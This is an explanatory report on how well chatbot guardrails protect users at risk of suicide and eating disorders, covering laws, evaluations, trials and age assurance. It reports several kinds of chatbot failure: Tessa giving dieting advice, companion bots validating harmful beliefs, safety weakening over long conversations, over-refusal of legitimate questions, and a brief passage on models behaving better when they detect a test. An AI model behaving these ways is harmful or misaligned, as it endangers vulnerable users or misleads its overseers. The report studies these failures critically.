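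California's SB 243 makes part of this compulsory for companion chatbots. Operators must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing the chatbot from showing users suicidal content, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Regulations Approved by California Gov. Newsom* (2025). The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The law also requires annual reporting. Publication lets outsiders compare an operator's promises with its chatbot's replies, but an operator can still carry out a sensible protocol badly.

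### Why long conversations are harder

A guardrail that works on a single message can fail after several hundred messages. OpenAI admits that parts of a model's safety training may weaken as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but much later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

A long conversation gives a chatbot many chances to fail. Suppose a chatbot replies safely to 99% of risky messages, and each reply is independent of the others. In a conversation with 50 such messages, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Real replies are not independent, and the actual chance may be higher, because an unsafe reply stays in the conversation and can influence the next one.

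The meaning of a message can also depend on what came before it. A question about finding a new home for a dog looks ordinary, but after an hour of messages about being a burden, it might be a warning sign of suicide. A classifier that reads one message at a time would miss the connection. If the user opens a new chat before asking about the dog, the model may not have access to the earlier messages.

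OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes about signs of serious risk, written by a specially trained model. ChatGPT can use these notes in later conversations for a limited time, and only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In internal tests on suicide and self-harm cases, safe replies improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones.

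These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates. A 50% relative improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors. A false note about self-harm could make ChatGPT treat someone as a suicide risk in a conversation about something else. Deleting the notes quickly limits that damage, but it also removes accurate warnings.

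### Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot

The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) withdrew its chatbot Tessa in May 2023 after it gave dieting advice to people it was supposed to protect from eating disorders. Tessa had done well in a randomised trial, so it is a useful example of how a chatbot can lose its guardrails.

*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to use Tessa or join a waiting list. After six months, the Tessa group's worries about weight and shape had fallen slightly more than the waiting-list group's (a standardised difference of 0.19). The Tessa group's odds of remaining free of a clinical eating disorder were about twice as high. The groups did not differ in depression, anxiety or acceptance of the ideal of thinness. These outcomes apply only to the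 version of Tessa in the trial, which chose its replies from a script.

The script for Tessa, a chatbot designed to prevent eating disorders, was an imperfect guardrail. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) reports that the development team reviewed 52,129 comments from 2,409 users over about six months. When one user wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends or achievements, Tessa told her to "keep on recognizing your great qualities". Tessa congratulated another user on her hard work after she set herself the goal of not eating.

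The team replaced much of the praise with neutral wording. Tessa now thanked users for thinking about their goals. This reply no longer praised the plan to stop eating, but it did not challenge it.

Tessa's crisis detector could raise false alarms. A user wrote that she was "only hurting myself with these conversations", meaning conversations about her body. The words "hurting myself" triggered questions about suicide. She answered no, but the exchange kept repeating itself until she gave up and never returned. The team kept the detector because it might catch a real crisis, and accepted that it would sometimes be wrong. Reading all the transcripts took at most 60 hours, so human review was practical for a chatbot of this size.

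In 2022, Cass, the company that operated Tessa, added a generative AI feature that wrote new answers to users' questions. Cass's chief executive told reporters that the change was part of NEDA's contract. NEDA's chief executive replied that Cass had never told the charity about the change and that the charity would not have approved it. Both accounts appear in Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023).

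Complaints about Tessa began before the scandal. In October 2022, the director of another charity reported that Tessa was telling her to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. Cass attributed this advice to the old script, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the original team, denied that her team had written it. Early in 2023, the new feature gave an answer that broke NEDA's guidelines. Someone dealt with the offending text each time, but the new feature stayed on.

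In May, Sharon Maxwell, who had once had an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people like her. It advised her on how much weight to lose each week and how far to cut her calories. Maxwell sent screenshots to NEDA, which took Tessa offline less than 24 hours later. About 2,500 people had used the chatbot, and Gizmodo points out that outsiders cannot tell how many of them received harmful advice.

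*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because even the original version contained an AI algorithm. This is partly right. The algorithm classified users' comments as positive or negative and helped select replies, so it could select a very bad one. However, only the generative feature could write a new diet plan.

The old script had limited what Tessa could say, but when Cass added a feature that let a model write its own replies, no check on the output replaced that limit. A general safety classifier might not have been enough because, as Maxwell noted, the same advice could sound harmless to most people. Tessa needed a rule written for its own users, such as "never give advice on losing weight", and a classifier that enforced it on every reply.

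A proper release process could have revealed the gap. The trial was no longer good evidence once Cass had changed how Tessa produced its answers, so the new version needed fresh tests before release. An operator that relies on another company's chatbot should have a contract that requires notice of such changes and lets the operator refuse them. NEDA responded well by withdrawing Tessa quickly in May, but the problem that emerged early in 2023 had already given both organisations a reason to switch off the feature.

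### When refusing does harm

Tessa said too much, but a chatbot can also hurt people through over-refusal, which means declining or blocking requests it could safely have answered. A nurse may need to know which signs of an overdose are urgent, and a father may want to know whether his daughter's messages suggest she is suicidal. If the chatbot refuses because the subject is dangerous, it withholds information that could protect someone.

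Those who favour strict guardrails can argue that wrongly refusing a request does much less harm than wrongly answering one. The nurse can consult a colleague and the father can call a helpline, but someone who receives instructions for suicide may die within the hour. Developers can also relax a strict rule later. OpenAI gives a similar argument for its stricter cybersecurity safeguards, which it plans to adjust as it learns from real use.

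This argument is strong as long as the people refused are safe and have somewhere else to go, but often they are the people at risk. If a chatbot ended every conversation that the classifier in the example flagged, it would cut off 1,350 people at risk of suicide as well as 9,985 others. Some of those at risk may, like Sophie Rottenberg, have told nobody else. A curt refusal could lead them to think the subject is shameful, or to turn to a chatbot with weaker safeguards.

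Operators also have a reason to underestimate the harm that refusals can cause. A dangerous reply leaves a transcript that a journalist or a court can read, but when a person gets a refusal and leaves without telling anyone, the transcript appears to show a guardrail working correctly.

It is better for a chatbot to refuse specific content than to refuse a whole subject. Detailed instructions for suicide are very dangerous and of little use to most people who ask about the topic, so strictly banning them does little harm. Refusing to talk about suicidal feelings takes away support without removing any danger. Safe completions work well with this rule because the model can leave out a method and still answer the rest of the message.

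Yuan and colleagues explain that, under OpenAI's approach to violence, the model should disengage if a user states a clear intention to harm, such as blowing up a building, even if the information requested would normally be allowed. Disengaging from a suicidal person would be a mistake because it would leave them alone in a crisis. OpenAI rightly trains its models separately for self-harm so that they continue the conversation.

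Operators can measure how often a chatbot refuses harmless requests. Yuan and colleagues' 620 test prompts on biological risks included some that only looked dangerous, to count unnecessary refusals. A similar test for suicide could include questions from nurses, novelists, worried parents and bereaved relatives. The operator should report both how many of these questions the chatbot wrongly refuses and how many real crises it misses, and check whether it refuses some groups of users more often than others.

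## Do guardrails reduce harm to users?

A chatbot can do well on tests of how often it refuses requests or misses a crisis and still leave its users no safer. Researchers would have to compare similar groups of people using the chatbot with and without a guardrail to find out whether the guardrail reduces harm. Operators have published many test results and a few figures from live traffic, but very little about what happened to users afterwards. Several trials have measured how chatbot users fared, but they compared whole products or styles of conversation, not guardrails.

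### OpenAI's claim of 65% to 80% fewer inadequate replies

OpenAI says its October 2025 update to ChatGPT cut inadequate replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. It counted replies as inadequate if they did not fully meet its own written standards. OpenAI estimated the reduction from real traffic, using the August version of GPT-5 as the baseline. It also had clinicians compare more than 1,800 replies from the new model and older ones, and ran automated tests on over 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas.

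| Area | Estimated fall in inadequate replies, live traffic | Fall found by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Automated test score, August model to new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The clinicians found smaller improvements, but they compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, so their figures do not contradict the others. All three methods showed improvement despite having different weaknesses, so replies probably did improve.

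The remaining danger is harder to estimate because OpenAI did not publish its starting rate of inadequate replies in live use. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how many such replies users still received. Progress was also uneven. On a set of hard cases about instructions for self-harm, OpenAI reported that the share of replies following its policy rose from 80.5% to 89.0%, so about one in nine still broke it.

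### A lower test score without worse live replies

In 2026, OpenAI began reporting tests in which a model plays a distressed user and adapts to ChatGPT's replies, trying to draw out one that breaks the company's safety policies. In the self-harm tests, the share of replies that broke the policies rose from 3.3% for the June version of ChatGPT's default model to 9.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). But when OpenAI tried the new model on live users, it saw no increase in bad replies about self-harm. It released the model in August and promised to investigate why the results differed.

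Despite the drop, the August model still scored well above the May version, which scored 0.852 on the same test. On a separate self-harm test with fixed conversations, the score barely moved, from 0.937 to 0.934. Scores had also fallen and risen before. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 had done worse on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, and GPT-5.2 then improved on all three. An operator can't assume that a new model is as safe as the one it replaces.

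The mismatch may arise because OpenAI runs these tests on the model alone. In the real product, a classifier may block a bad reply, or the system may send the conversation to another model. The live experiments would then show no increase even though the model had become worse.

The simulated users may also expose a weakness that real users seldom encounter, since most people who mention suicide to ChatGPT are not trying to make it fail. Like OpenAI's earlier tests, this one concentrates on cases that the company's models had handled badly. The GPT-5.1 system card describes OpenAI's prepared tests as closer to a "worst case", typically very long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models.

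More worryingly, the live measurements may have missed the problem. OpenAI can grade a reply to someone at risk only if its system first detects the risk. If the new model does worse mainly with people who only hint at suicide, the system may miss those conversations.

The live experiments could also have been too small to detect an increase in bad replies. Suppose that 1% of replies to messages with signs of suicidal thoughts are bad, and that a new model raises this to 1.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, OpenAI would need to grade about 7,700 such replies from each model. These signs appear in about 0.05% of messages, so each model would have to answer roughly 15 million messages. ChatGPT has enough users for that, but OpenAI has not said how large its experiments were or how big an increase they could rule out.

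If other guardrails caught the bad replies, users were protected as long as those guardrails kept working. But if the live measurements missed bad replies, more people in danger received them without anyone noticing. OpenAI could help settle which explanation is right by running the simulated conversations through the complete product and publishing both scores.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) provides partial evidence. It reports tests on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the danger. OpenAI ran these tests with and without "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from a user's separate conversations. This comparison can isolate the effect of one guardrail, at least in a test. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor in all of these tests while refusing fewer harmless requests.

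The same card warns that OpenAI can learn less from its alignment tests when a model detects that it is being tested. These tests check whether a model stays within its instructions and authority. If a model also detects that a simulated crisis is a test, its score may overstate how well it behaves with real people.

### Independent tests of finished products

Outsiders usually can't remove a company's guardrails, but they can test the product the public uses. Researchers from IMDA, the Singaporean regulator, and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested six products this way in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026).

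A language model simulated six people, including teenagers and an elderly widow, in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. The person was thinking about suicide in every conversation, and in half of them had also begun to plan it. Another model, GPT-5.4, checked each of the chatbots' replies for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as confirming a harmful belief, minimising the person's distress or taking the place of professional care. The chatbots tested included three Character.AI characters.

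| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Even Claude, which did best, behaved harmfully at least once in 46.7% of its conversations. When the person moved from thinking about suicide to planning it, GPT-5.5's rate fell from 23.3% to 10.0%, but Grok's rose from 65% to 100%, and Replika's average rose from 6 to 18 harmful instances per conversation.

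A crisis protocol can fail even after it detects the danger. Grok recognised the risk in 85% of conversations but still behaved harmfully five or more times in nearly as many. An operator that reports only how many crises it detects leaves out how the chatbot responded, which matters most to the user.

There are reasons to be cautious about the exact percentages:

- An OpenAI model did the marking, which may have favoured or disadvantaged particular companies' chatbots.
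- Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour. Only four agreed with the definition of "substituting professional care", which was also the behaviour that rose most in companion apps when the person began to plan suicide. The researchers revised their definitions after the review.
- The simulated people used the languages and speech of Singapore, including Singlish, which some models may handle less well.
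- The researchers tested the products between May and July 2026, and operators have updated some of them since.

Safety scores depend on which model does the marking. With help from the maker of the mental-health chatbot Ash, Hull and colleagues tested the model behind it with its guardrails switched off. On a scale where lower is safer, one marking model gave it 1.39, against a median of 4.48 for nine leading general models. A marking model from another company's family gave 2.47 and 5.47. The ranking stayed the same, but both figures were about a point higher, so small differences between products mean little.

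The gaps that Liao and colleagues found are probably too large for marking errors alone to explain. But the gaps do not show how much the guardrails contributed, because the products also differ in their models, training and purpose. Liao and colleagues say that their data cannot separate these causes.

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* points out that nobody has shown that scores on these tests predict safety or outcomes among high-risk users. A reply that clinicians rate highly could still leave a suicidal person feeling dismissed.

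### What operators know about live use

Operators can study real conversations on a scale that outsiders can't. OpenAI ran about 36 million automated classifications on more than 3 million conversations for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). The classifiers looked for signs such as loneliness or dependence, and nobody read the conversations. The team also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months and collected 4,076 survey responses.

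A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. Average safety figures for all users can obscure what happens to this group, so operators should report results for their heaviest users separately.

OpenAI published the instructions for these classifiers, so other researchers can use them on conversations they have collected themselves. They can't run the classifiers on ChatGPT's traffic, and they can't check how OpenAI chose the conversations behind its 65% to 80% estimate, whether it graded them correctly, or whether it ran other experiments with less flattering results. The company may be reporting honestly, but readers have to trust it.

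Even a chatbot's operator knows little about what happens to users after they stop writing. If someone's last message is about suicide, the operator cannot tell from the log whether they called a friend, moved to another chatbot, fell asleep or died.

Smaller services can follow their users more closely. In the pilot study *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered a safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and decided that none required them to contact the person. This is evidence that a small team can keep up with its alerts, but the pilot could not show whether an alert would have helped someone in real danger, because no participant met the study's conditions for making contact.

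Users' accounts can help check guardrails without relying on the operator. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* surveyed 202 adults with recent mental-health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Those who had thought about suicide in the past year relied on AI more than the others and reported more chatbot behaviour that made harm easier. They may have asked riskier questions or remembered bad replies more clearly, so the survey cannot measure a failure rate. But operators have reason to doubt that their guardrails work as well for the people most at risk as they do for the average user.

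More evidence may come from lawsuits, which can make internal records public. According to OpenAI, a number of mental-health cases involving ChatGPT are now part of a single proceeding in California. However, the records of people who sued would be weak evidence about typical users.

### What the trials compared

Randomised trials provide the best evidence about outcomes because they assign treatments by chance, so the groups should otherwise be similar. Four trials from 2025 come up often in discussions of chatbot safety. The conclusions each trial can support depend on its comparison group.

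| Chatbot | Participants and length | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 210 adults, 8 weeks | Therabot or a waiting list |
| Woebot | 160 adults, 2 weeks | Generated replies or mostly scripted ones |
| ChatGPT | 981 adults, 4 weeks | Text or two kinds of voice, and three kinds of conversation |
| Replika | 183 adults, 3 weeks | Replika or word games |

The most encouraging results came from Therabot, a generative chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College trained on dialogues between therapists and patients. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues) tested it with people who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After both four and eight weeks, symptoms had fallen more among those given Therabot than among those waiting for it. The average fall for people with depression was 51%, according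 to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). That fall is measured from the start of the trial, so it includes any improvement that would have happened without Therabot.

Staff also supervised Therabot during the trial. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. The trial does not show how participants would have fared without this supervision, so a company that released the same chatbot without the staff could not rely on the result.

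Improvement is even harder to interpret without a comparison group. Hull and colleagues followed 299 Ash users and found large falls in depression and anxiety after ten weeks. But people tend to look for help when they feel worst, and many would have improved without it. The researchers also classed more than half the users as not responding.

The Woebot trial looked at guardrails most directly. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) gave 81 people a version of Woebot in which a language model wrote some of the replies and 79 people a version with scripted rules. In the generative version, software checked every message for concerning language and off-topic content before passing it to the model, then checked the model's reply for banned words and correct formatting. The model also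 had instructions not to diagnose, give medical advice or use offensive language.

The team reviewed all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke the rules. The true rate of violations could still be about one in 700, and possibly higher because the replies came from only 81 people. The rules were also narrow. When a user said they were "hungover", the chatbot replied that drinking too much can mean having a good time and "creating memories". The reviewers called this reply undesirable but passed it because it broke no rule.

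Both groups in the Woebot trial had the classifier for concerning language, so comparing them cannot show whether it helped anyone. The researchers, who all worked for Woebot's maker, did not design the trial to detect differences in outcomes. They also excluded people who had recently attempted suicide or who had a plan or intention to attempt it. The trial is good evidence that a tightly controlled chatbot can follow simple rules for two weeks with lower-risk users.

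*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the ChatGPT trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

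After four weeks, people who talked to ChatGPT by voice were very slightly less lonely and less dependent on it than people who typed, after adjusting for time spent using it. Compared with typing, the engaging voice was associated with a loneliness score 0.03 points lower on a scale from 1 to 4 and a dependence score 0.11 points lower on a scale from 1 to 5. These differences shrank or disappeared among people who used ChatGPT for longer each day.

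People who spent more time with ChatGPT were also lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers did not randomise the time people spent, so lonely people may simply have talked for longer, though many accounts treat the result as evidence that heavy use is harmful. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than not using it.

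In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had people spend at least ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika or, as a control, playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect they thought the activity had on their relationships. People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger, mostly positive effects on their social lives, but this is a correlation.

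This result is reassuring only about very large effects. With about 77 people in each group, a trial would usually detect a difference of 0.45 standard deviations or more, but it could easily miss a moderate benefit or harm. Three weeks of paid use is also a poor guide to the effects of long-term use.

All of these comparisons with a waiting list or another activity tested the product with its guardrails included. Even if Replika's users had done better than the people playing word games, the comparison could not have shown whether the guardrails helped, made no difference or reduced the benefit. The same limitation applies to a more recent trial of the Flourish app, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), which found gains in positive feelings and no effect on negative ones.

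### Has anyone randomised a guardrail?

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned users to have a crisis guardrail or not and then compared how the two groups fared. OpenAI's live experiments probably come closest in scale, but the published results cover ChatGPT's replies rather than what happened to users.

The study closest in design to a test of guardrails appeared in *Science*. As Tappin describes it in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, people discussed a real conflict in their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one were more likely to think they were in the right and less likely to think they should apologise. Developers train models to be less sycophantic, so this is evidence that a behaviour guardrails target can change what people think.

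But in one of the experiments, the researchers told the non-sycophantic chatbot to regard the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. A well-designed guardrail would not make a chatbot condemn everyone, so the experiment may exaggerate what ordinary training against sycophancy would achieve. The researchers also measured people's views straight after the conversation, so they did not find out who later apologised or whether apologising was wise.

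Together with the ChatGPT trial, this study shows that researchers can randomise a chatbot's behaviour and measure the effect on people. Nothing technical prevents them from testing a guardrail the same way.

### What would users have done without the chatbot?

A chatbot's effect is the difference between what happened to its users and what would have happened to them without it (the counterfactual). Tappin argues that much of the debate about chatbots overlooks the counterfactual, and that the same use can look good or bad depending on the alternative.

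One of his examples is Therabot, which was compared with a waiting list. Being on a waiting list can be stressful, and some research suggests that it makes symptoms worse, which would make the chatbot look better than it is. Therabot might have shown no advantage over a human therapist or a support group. But for someone who cannot find a therapist, the real alternative may be months of waiting. A fairer trial would compare the chatbot with more than one alternative. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, showed that this is practical by assigning 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or questionnaires alone.

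Research on loneliness shows that a chatbot's measured benefit depends on what it is compared with. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked to a chatbot every day for a week were significantly less lonely than a control group on four of the seven days. Tappin describes another experiment from the same project, in which 15 minutes with a chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as 15 minutes with a stranger online, while watching YouTube did not reduce it. Nobody compared the chatbot with an evening with friends, the alternative that critics of companion apps worry about most.

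Measuring whether a guardrail reduces harm requires comparing the same chatbot with and without it. When a guardrail ends a conversation or sends the user elsewhere, the comparison also has to include what the user does next. If a chatbot refuses to talk about suicide, for example, the effect depends on whether the user then calls a helpline, opens a less careful chatbot or tells nobody.

Most of the people surveyed in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* were already receiving clinical care, and their most common reason for turning to AI was that they did not want to burden others. Being told to "talk to someone you trust" may do little for a person who is using a chatbot to avoid doing that. The more serious people's problems were, the less they wanted a chatbot to escalate a crisis. Escalation may still be right, since people in a crisis may reject help that would save them, but an operator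 cannot assume that users who are shown a helpline number will call it.

To find out what chatbots replace, Tappin suggests borrowing methods from social media research, such as time diaries and experiments in which people stop using a product for a while. The answer may change as more people use chatbots, because friends who would once have been free to talk may be using chatbots instead.

### Rare deaths and small trials

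Suicide is the harm that guardrails most need to prevent, but trials of the present size are too small to measure it. If 20 in every 100,000 users would die by suicide in a year, researchers would expect 0.04 deaths among 210 people over a year. If a guardrail prevented a tenth of the deaths, they would need to follow about 7.4 million people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction.

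For some guardrails, operators should rely on expert judgement rather than outcome trials. A chatbot should withhold instructions for suicide, for example, whether or not a trial has shown that this saves lives. Some people go further and conclude that outcome trials are pointless in general.

The argument is weaker for guardrails that might either help or harm users. Alerting a relative, carrying over a warning from an old conversation or repeatedly showing a helpline number could save one person but drive another away. Expert judgement is least reliable here because clinicians often disagree about which reply is best.

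Trials could also concentrate on people at higher risk. If 500 in every 100,000 of them would die in a year, a trial would need about 300,000 people in each group to detect the same one-tenth reduction. That is still enormous, but OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

A more practical trial would measure more common outcomes, such as distress, suicide attempts and whether people sought help. It should measure several of these, because one may improve without the others. For example, a guardrail could increase calls to helplines without reducing suicide attempts, so researchers should not treat a call as proof that someone is safer.

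### How a staged rollout could measure the effect

Operators often release a new feature to a few users before giving it to everyone. If they released a guardrail this way, chose at random who got it first, and tracked what happened to users, the release could serve as a trial. Everyone would eventually receive the guardrail, and nobody would lose a protection they already had.

A feature like OpenAI's safety summaries, which improved replies in tests but contained some errors, would be suitable for a trial. OpenAI found that users in everyday chats had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. An operator that has not yet released such a feature could divide willing adult users into three groups.

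| Group | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–8 | Weeks 9–12 | Weeks 13–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Existing guardrails | New guardrail added | New guardrail added | New guardrail added |
| B | Existing guardrails | Existing guardrails | New guardrail added | New guardrail added |
| C | Existing guardrails | Existing guardrails | Existing guardrails | New guardrail added |

Researchers would compare group A with groups B and C during weeks 5 to 8. The comparison must cover the same weeks because mood changes with holidays and seasons, and Fang and colleagues could not separate these changes from the effects of using ChatGPT. The first four weeks would show whether the groups were similar to begin with.

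The researchers would have to identify people at risk in the same way in every group. Otherwise, a new guardrail that flagged milder cases would seem more effective than it was, because the people it flagged would have been in less danger from the start. The researchers could use the old detector to identify people at risk in all three groups, and also compare the groups as a whole, including people who weren't flagged.

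Short surveys could then ask users about distress, self-harm, contact with other people and whether they have sought help. Phang and colleagues have already linked ChatGPT users' survey answers to automated classifications of their conversations, so the method is feasible. With separate permission, researchers could also use health records, which would include some people who stopped answering the surveys. They should also count users who leave for another chatbot, because an operator's figures can improve when a guardrail drives away the people it was meant to help.

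Suppose 20% of people at risk seek help within a month and the new guardrail raises this to 22%. Detecting this difference would take about 6,500 survey answers from people at risk in each group. If one in ten replied, the operator would have to invite 65,000 people per group. ChatGPT has enough users for this, but the operator of a small companion app would have to work with other operators or settle for detecting only larger effects.

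Such a trial is ethical only if there is real uncertainty about whether the guardrail helps. If an operator already has strong evidence that it prevents serious harm, it is wrong to withhold it from anyone, even for eight weeks. An independent committee should decide before the rollout whether the evidence is that strong, and then monitor the results as they arrive. It should be able to stop the trial if either version proves dangerous, and should review every known death or suicide attempt without waiting for a statistical result.

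Consent is harder, because a person in crisis cannot properly weigh a request to join a study. The operator would have to ask all users in advance, when most of them are well. Those who agreed might differ from those who refused, particularly in how much they trusted the company, and that would limit what researchers could learn from the trial. But enrolling people secretly would repeat the mistake of the Zurich experiment on Reddit.

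Someone who reports in a survey that they plan to end their life needs a quick response from a person, so the operator would have to pay for trained staff throughout the trial. Because the survey answers and health records would be extremely sensitive, an outside research body should hold them so that the operator cannot use them for advertising or sell them in a bankruptcy.

That outside body should also analyse the results, under a contract that lets it publish whatever it finds. The operator should sign this contract before the first group receives the guardrail, because it will have the most reason to hide the results if they show that a popular feature hurts people.

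## Finding out which users are children

A trial that enrols only adults works only if the operator knows which users are adults, and operators have traditionally just asked. According to MarketBeat, people signing up for ChatGPT in August 2025 only had to type in a birthdate. New laws require age assurance, which means any method of establishing whether a user is a child, from checking identity documents to estimating age from behaviour.

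Age is the one demographic fact that operators increasingly have to establish about each user. They need it so that they can treat children differently, whereas the purpose of fairness monitoring is to find differences in treatment that shouldn't exist. An operator can test whether a chatbot serves women worse than men without knowing each user's gender, by changing a name in a test message or studying volunteers, and the remedy is to change the chatbot for everyone. Age assurance ends in a decision about one person's account, so a mistake affects that person.

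### Five ways to establish age

No published test appears to compare the five main methods on the same chatbot's users, so any ranking by accuracy has to be rough.

| Method | Accuracy | Privacy cost | How a child could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | Only as good as the user's honesty | Very low | Type an earlier year of birth |
| Signal from a device or app store | Only as good as the age entered when someone set up the device | Low, since the app receives an age range | Use an adult's device, or a browser that sends no signal |
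| Facial estimation | Good for young children, poor near 18 | Moderate, since it needs a picture of the face | Ask someone older to pose |
| Identity document | High, especially with a matching selfie | High, since it can reveal a name and exact date of birth | Borrow or forge a document |
| Prediction from behaviour | Varies with the system and the data | Moderate to high, since the operator analyses everyone's activity | Imitate an adult, or keep opening new accounts |

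California is relying heavily on device signals to determine users' ages. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), a law firm's guide, describes a California law that requires operating systems to collect a user's age at account setup. Apps then receive a signal giving one of four age ranges: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. A developer who receives the signal legally counts as knowing the user's age range.

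The app learns little else about the person, which is an advantage. But if a child sets up a phone and enters the wrong birth year, every app on it receives the wrong age range. The signal may then be no better than self-declaration. Colorado has passed a similar law for devices, whose duties start in January 2028, according to Recording Law's *Colorado Signs Device-Level Age-Check Law (SB26-051)*.

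Facial age estimation has trouble near the legal cutoff of 18, because a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old can look the same age. An operator can add a margin, for example by accepting only users the software estimates to be 21 or older. This stops more minors but sends more people aged 18 to 20 to a stricter check.

Checking identity documents avoids this problem, but it could link a user's legal name to a conversation about depression or abuse. Cryptographic methods can reduce that risk by revealing only that the user is an adult.

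### ChatGPT's age prediction

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction based on users' behaviour on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals as the age of the account, the times of day when someone is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics people discuss. OpenAI says it defaults to the safer experience when it lacks enough information or isn't confident about a user's age.

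If OpenAI's system classifies an adult as someone who may be under 18, it moves the account into teen mode and emails the user. The account stays active, and the adult can appeal through the company Persona. Persona asks for a live selfie, a government document or both, depending on the country. It deletes these within seven days and gives OpenAI a date of birth or an estimated age, but not the images. After a successful check, OpenAI removes the teen protections and stops predicting that person's age.

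People can also email OpenAI to object to its use of their data for age prediction. But an adult who wants neither a prediction nor a face scan has few good options. The main way to stop the prediction is to complete a check through Persona, which isn't available to every account, according to the help page.

OpenAI admits that the system is imperfect, but neither the announcement nor the help page gives an error rate. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many children the system misses or how many adults it restricts.

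Even a good system for identifying children could miss many of them and wrongly flag many adults. Suppose a chatbot has a million accounts, 10% of them belonging to minors, and its system catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. The system would miss 10,000 minors and wrongly flag 45,000 adults.

| | Flagged as minors | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
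| Adults | 45,000 | 855,000 | 900,000 |

Among a million users, the system misses 10,000 minors and restricts 45,000 adults, a third of the 135,000 people it flags. At a billion users, the same rates would leave 10 million minors in the adult version and put 45 million adults in teen mode.

These flags are still far more reliable than those for suicide risk, because minors are much more common than people in crisis.

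An adult mistaken for a minor loses some features and has to send a selfie or a document to get them back, while a minor mistaken for an adult gets none of the protections and has little reason to report the mistake. An operator can therefore learn something about how often it wrongly restricts adults by counting successful appeals, but it would have to check the ages of a random sample of users to find out how many minors it misses.

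### Adam's Law in California

California's Senate Bill 1119 is known as Adam's Law, in memory of Adam Raine, who had conversations with ChatGPT before taking his own life in 2025 at the age of 16. The governor signed it on 10 September 2026. It keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot and exemption for customer service bots. It probably covers some general assistants as well as companion apps.

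Under the text published by CalMatters (2026), operators can choose to determine each user's age, using the device signal where there is one. Eichen and Leong expect regulations from the state's attorney general to set the standard for browsers. The draft accepts facial estimation, identity documents and cryptographic checks, but not self-declaration.

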